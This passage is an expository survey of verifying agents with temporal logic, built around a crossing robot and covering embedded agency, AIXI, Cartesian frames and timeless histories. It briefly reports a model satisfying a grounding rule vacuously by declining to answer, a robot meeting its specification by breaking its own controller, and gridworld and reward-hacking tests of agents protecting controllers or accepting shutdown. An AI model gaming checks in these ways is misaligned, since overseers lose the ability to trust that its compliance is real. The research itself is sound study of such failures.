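Elkoussy and Perez test a related rule, that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in some tool result. They asked three models where to find functions and classes in 16 software projects. Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that it was relying on what it had learned in training. When told to use only what it had retrieved, it satisfied the rule in 3.7% of runs, mostly by declining to answer, which satisfies the rule vacuously because there are no names, paths or numbers to check.

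Designers who want a belief operator can store the beliefs outside the language model. For the crossing robot, the runtime could store `clear` when the sensor reads clear, delete it when the sensor detects someone, and pass on a request to move only while `clear` is stored. The formula G (m → BEL `clear`) then has a definite meaning, and a model checker can prove it. However, BEL refers only to what the runtime has stored, and the language model may be acting on a different belief.

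## When the agent is part of the world it acts on

So far, the crossing robot has always read and set the same variables, and nothing in the world could change its rule. Each history has been one sequence of states, as if the robot and the pedestrians shared a clock. A real robot's sensor can come loose, its controller can overheat, and its parts may run on separate clocks.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that most theories of rational action rely on a separation between agent and environment that real agents lack. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can't be altered by anything in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Agents like Emmy have no well-defined inputs and outputs and are smaller than their environment. They can reason about and change themselves, and they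 are made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is defined on the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The rule m = ¬s relies on the same assumption.

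### The designer's logic and the agent's

How serious this objection is depends on who uses the logic. *Formal Methods in DAI* distinguishes an external language, in which a designer specifies and verifies an agent, from an internal language, in which the agent itself reasons. One logic can rarely serve as both, because the designer needs to describe complicated behaviour, while the agent has to reach conclusions in time to act.

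A designer outside the system can describe the robot and the street in one specification, with the robot's circuits as variables like any others. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a probabilistic version of this description, a joint model with no outside input. Two histories count as the same state in this model if every possible continuation has the same probability after either one.

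However, a joint model describes only what happens when the agent follows its actual rule. If the robot follows m = ¬s, the model contains no trace on which the robot moves when the reading is positive, so it doesn't show what would happen if it did. The designer can find out by changing the rule and building another model, but a robot that reasons from a model that includes itself can't do this.

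### A controller that can break

The designer's problem needs only one more variable at the crossing. Let b be true while the robot's controller is intact. The robot follows its rule while b is true, and otherwise m can take any value:

G (b → (m ↔ ¬s))

Designers of fault-tolerant systems have long specified systems whose own components can fail. *Specifying and Verifying Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Lamport and Merz, 1994) specifies a solution to the Byzantine generals problem, in which faulty processors may behave arbitrarily. Lamport and Merz call this an engineering exercise that needs no new scientific ideas.

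Suppose the sensor reports everyone, the world moves first, and the robot starts in {b, m}. The number of reachable states rises from three to nine, because the robot can either move or stay in each of the three situations where its controller is broken. One of the new states is {p, s, m}, so G ¬(p ∧ m) fails. In the counterexample {b, m}, {p, s, m}, the controller breaks just as someone steps out, and the robot drives at them even though its sensor has reported them.

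The proof works again if the designer assumes G b. The weaker assumption G (p → b) is also enough, since a broken robot can't hit anyone in an empty crossing, but it is hard to justify if people can bump into the robot and break it. The progress requirement, GF ¬s → GF m, needs only FG b, because it still holds if someone eventually repairs the robot for good. FG b is not enough for safety, which can fail during a single step with a broken controller.

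Now suppose the robot can break its own controller, which overheats whenever the robot moves at two steps in a row. The rule m = ¬s then leads to this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the crossing (p) | no | no | no | yes |
| Sensor reports someone (s) | no | no | no | yes |
| Controller intact (b) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robot moves (m) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The robot follows its rule for as long as it can, and then hits someone. If G b is an assumption, the robot has still met its specification, because it made the assumption false. This is the same loophole as with the robot that trips its own sensor.

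The designer can close it by moving G b into the guarantee and assuming only what the world can deliver:

b ∧ X b ∧ G ((b ∧ X b ∧ ¬(m ∧ X m)) → XX b)

This means the controller starts intact and stays intact unless the robot moves twice in a row. The robot can now meet all its requirements by moving exactly when the sensor is clear and it did not move at the previous step. It never moves twice in a row, so b stays true and the robot keeps following its rule. If the sensor is clear infinitely often, the robot moves infinitely often, since it skips a clear reading only when it has just moved.

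A synthesis tool needs one further change, because the robot controls m only while b is true. Labelled steps could record who changes m, or the designer can split m into two variables. The robot sets c, its command, and the world sets d, which represents what the robot does when broken. Replacing m with (b ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ d) gives every variable a fixed owner again.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether learning agents protect their own controllers. An agent walks across a grid to a gold coin worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. On the way, it can drink whisky for 5 points, but most of its later moves are then random. They trained the learning program Rainbow with two update rules. The version trained with the rule called Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, while the standard version drank it and scored lower.

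In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the task, with no training and no explanation of the rewards. Average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45. However, a high score does not show that a model recognised the danger to its controller. In another task, one model appeared to accept being shut down because it mistook the tile that interrupts it for something to collect.

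### Changes the designer can foresee

Letting m take any value after damage is the cautious choice. If the designer knows which rule the robot will follow next, adding a variable for the current mode is more precise. *Model Checking of Adaptive Programs with Mode-extended Linear Temporal Logic* adds modes to LTL and translates the program and its requirements into input for the model checker NuSMV. Another extension, A-LTL, specifies how a system may change from one program into another. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) describes a tool that checks such requirements while the system runs.

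The interface can change as well. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) considers requirements that stay the same while the observable actions change. If one action becomes a sequence, a designer can replace it in the formula with the new actions, joined by X, but this is not sound for every LTL formula. For example, suppose a new robot releases its brake (r) and then drives (d) at the next step. Replacing m in G ¬(p ∧ m) gives

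G ¬(p ∧ r ∧ X d)

This forbids the robot from releasing its brake in front of someone and then driving, but it allows the robot to hit a person who arrives between the two actions.

### Reasoning from the inside

The problem is harder for the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

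Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, vacuously, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. The agent's logic can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
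4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a logic can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

This is like Wayne's vacuous formula for the temperature controller, whose left side was never true. Wayne could fix that formula from outside, but here the agent's own choice keeps the left side false, and the agent makes that choice because of the proof. A crossing robot that reasoned this way could stay put at an empty crossing because it had proved "if I move, I will hit someone."

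In the comments on the forum version of *Embedded Agency*, one reader suggests using relevance logic, in which a false premise does not imply every statement. That would block step 2, but it does not settle what the agent should conclude about the option it doesn't take. Another reader objects that no agent could be certain of its own program.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure of its situation can go wrong in the same way within that 95%. They also imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It associates turning right with being broken and expects bad results, so it always turns left. The crossing robot with the variable b has the same difficulty, because it moves at a positive reading only on traces where its controller is broken. It can't learn from those traces what would happen if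 it moved on purpose. Having the agent occasionally try each action at random provides some evidence, but an action can have different results when the agent takes it as a matter of policy.

Predictions cause trouble too. Suppose the robot displays q when it predicts that someone will be in the crossing at the next step, and a mischievous pedestrian always does the opposite:

G (X p ↔ ¬q)

The requirement that the predictions be right, G (q ↔ X p), is then false on every trace. The designer can write both formulas and prove that no robot meets the requirement, but this doesn't help the robot decide what to display. Two robots at opposite ends of the crossing can also get stuck if each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, because each simulation contains another, without end.

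AIXI can't represent an opponent like itself either, because another AIXI falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). One way round this is to use reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI built on such oracles, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

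Wyeth and Hutter also analyse a more direct approach, in which the agent predicts its actions and observations as one sequence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent fails to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back. A standard adjustment to the probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. The bad sequences are worst cases, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself.

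An agent that can change also has to decide how far to trust its future self. If it trusts that self simply because it trusts its own reasoning, its logic becomes inconsistent. Trusting without good reason may also lead it to put tasks off forever. For example, a robot that has to satisfy F m could wait at every step because it expects to move later. An outside observer can prove that the robot will move, but the robot can't always use that proof to justify trusting itself.

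### Dividing the same world in different ways

If the boundary between agent and environment isn't fixed, a designer may want to compare several boundaries. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a way to do this. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each pair of options. At the crossing, W could contain the four combinations of p and m. If the agent is a robot that can't see, the frame is

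| | Empty | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | { } | {p} |
| Move | {m} | {p, m} |

Now let the agent be an engineer who decides how a robot with a perfect sensor responds to people:

| | Empty | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | {m} | {p} |
| Chase | { } | {p, m} |

Both tables contain the same four worlds, but their agents can ensure different things. An agent can ensure a condition if every world in some row meets it. The blind robot can ensure that it moves, but not that it moves exactly when the crossing is empty. The reverse is true of the engineer. Swapping a table's rows and columns makes the pedestrian the agent.

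Garrabrant and colleagues relate frames to each other through pairs of functions called morphisms. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. For example, both tables have morphisms to a larger one with the rows "stay", "move", "avoid" and "chase". Here g sends each option to the row with the same name, and h leaves the columns as they are. The larger frame describes an agent with all the options of the other two.

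A frame can also represent a loss of control. Suppose we add a column to the first table in which the controller is broken and the robot drives at someone regardless of what it chooses. Both rows then contain {p, m} in that column, so the robot can no longer ensure that nobody gets hit.

In a Cartesian frame, the options can be whole strategies and the worlds whole traces. A specification is then realizable exactly when some row contains only traces that satisfy it. But such a table is far too large to write out. Even for ten steps, a robot that reads one bit per step and remembers everything has 2²⁰⁴⁶ strategies. Cartesian frames have a calculus for combining and comparing agents, but no counterpart to model checking that works from a compact description of the system. Each frame also still has an agent that chooses freely from outside its environment, so frames don't show how an agent like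 Emmy should reason about herself.

### Histories without a single clock

*Against Time in Agent Models* (Wentworth, 2022) questions the global sequence of states. In its example from distributed computing, two processes run at once. Process 1 changes a database entry from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to a cache, which stores a copy of the entry. Process 2 reads the database and then writes what it read to the same cache. Each process has a definite order, but nothing determines how their steps interleave.

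No single timeline can represent this. The first step of process 2 has no fixed order relative to either step of process 1, so a timeline that added no order would have to place it at the same time as both, which is impossible because those two steps happen one after the other. Wentworth therefore represents a history as a directed graph without loops, in which an arrow means that one computation feeds into another. An agent is a chunk of this graph, and its boundary is the cut between the chunk and the rest. He calls this picture of the boundary "not-quite-right" but a good starting point.

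A specification permits a set of traces, which can include every interleaving, so the argument is decisive only against a single trace. In only one of the six interleavings here, process 2 reads "foo" before the change and writes it to the cache last, which leaves the cache wrong. A model checker would find that trace. However, the number of interleavings grows quickly, and two processes with ten steps each have 184,756.

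In the comments, Ramana Kumar points out that real computers can produce results that no interleaving allows. Suppose X and Y both start at 0. One program sets X to 1 and then reads Y, while another sets Y to 1 and then reads X. In every interleaving, at least one program reads a 1, because the program that writes second reads after both writes. On some hardware, however, both can read 0. Kumar explains that reads and writes are not indivisible steps at the hardware level. A designer can still use traces, but has to model the smaller steps inside each read and write.

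Among the other commenters, Alex Mennen notes that time is only partially ordered in physics too, so intuitions that fit special relativity should also work for computation. Leon Lang doubts that the graph gives a clean boundary. In an ordinary causal model, each node depends only on its direct causes and independent noise, but in the database example the result also depends on timing. If any part of the environment can read what the agent writes, a simple cut won't separate the agent from the environment. Lang later added that he had probably misunderstood, and that Wentworth does intend a model with independent noise but doesn't explain how to build it.

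At the crossing, the graph would let the designer state safety without a shared clock. G ¬(p ∧ m) means that p and m are never true at the same moment, but "the same moment" has no definite meaning if the robot's steps and the person's are unordered. The designer could instead require that for every visit by the robot and every visit by a person, the arrows guarantee that one visitor leaves before the other enters. This requirement rules out a collision in every interleaving, and it would remain correct if the robot's parts ran at different speeds. But Wentworth's proposal includes neither a language for such requirements nor a procedure for checking them. To use an LTL model checker, the designer has to turn the graph back into a set of traces.
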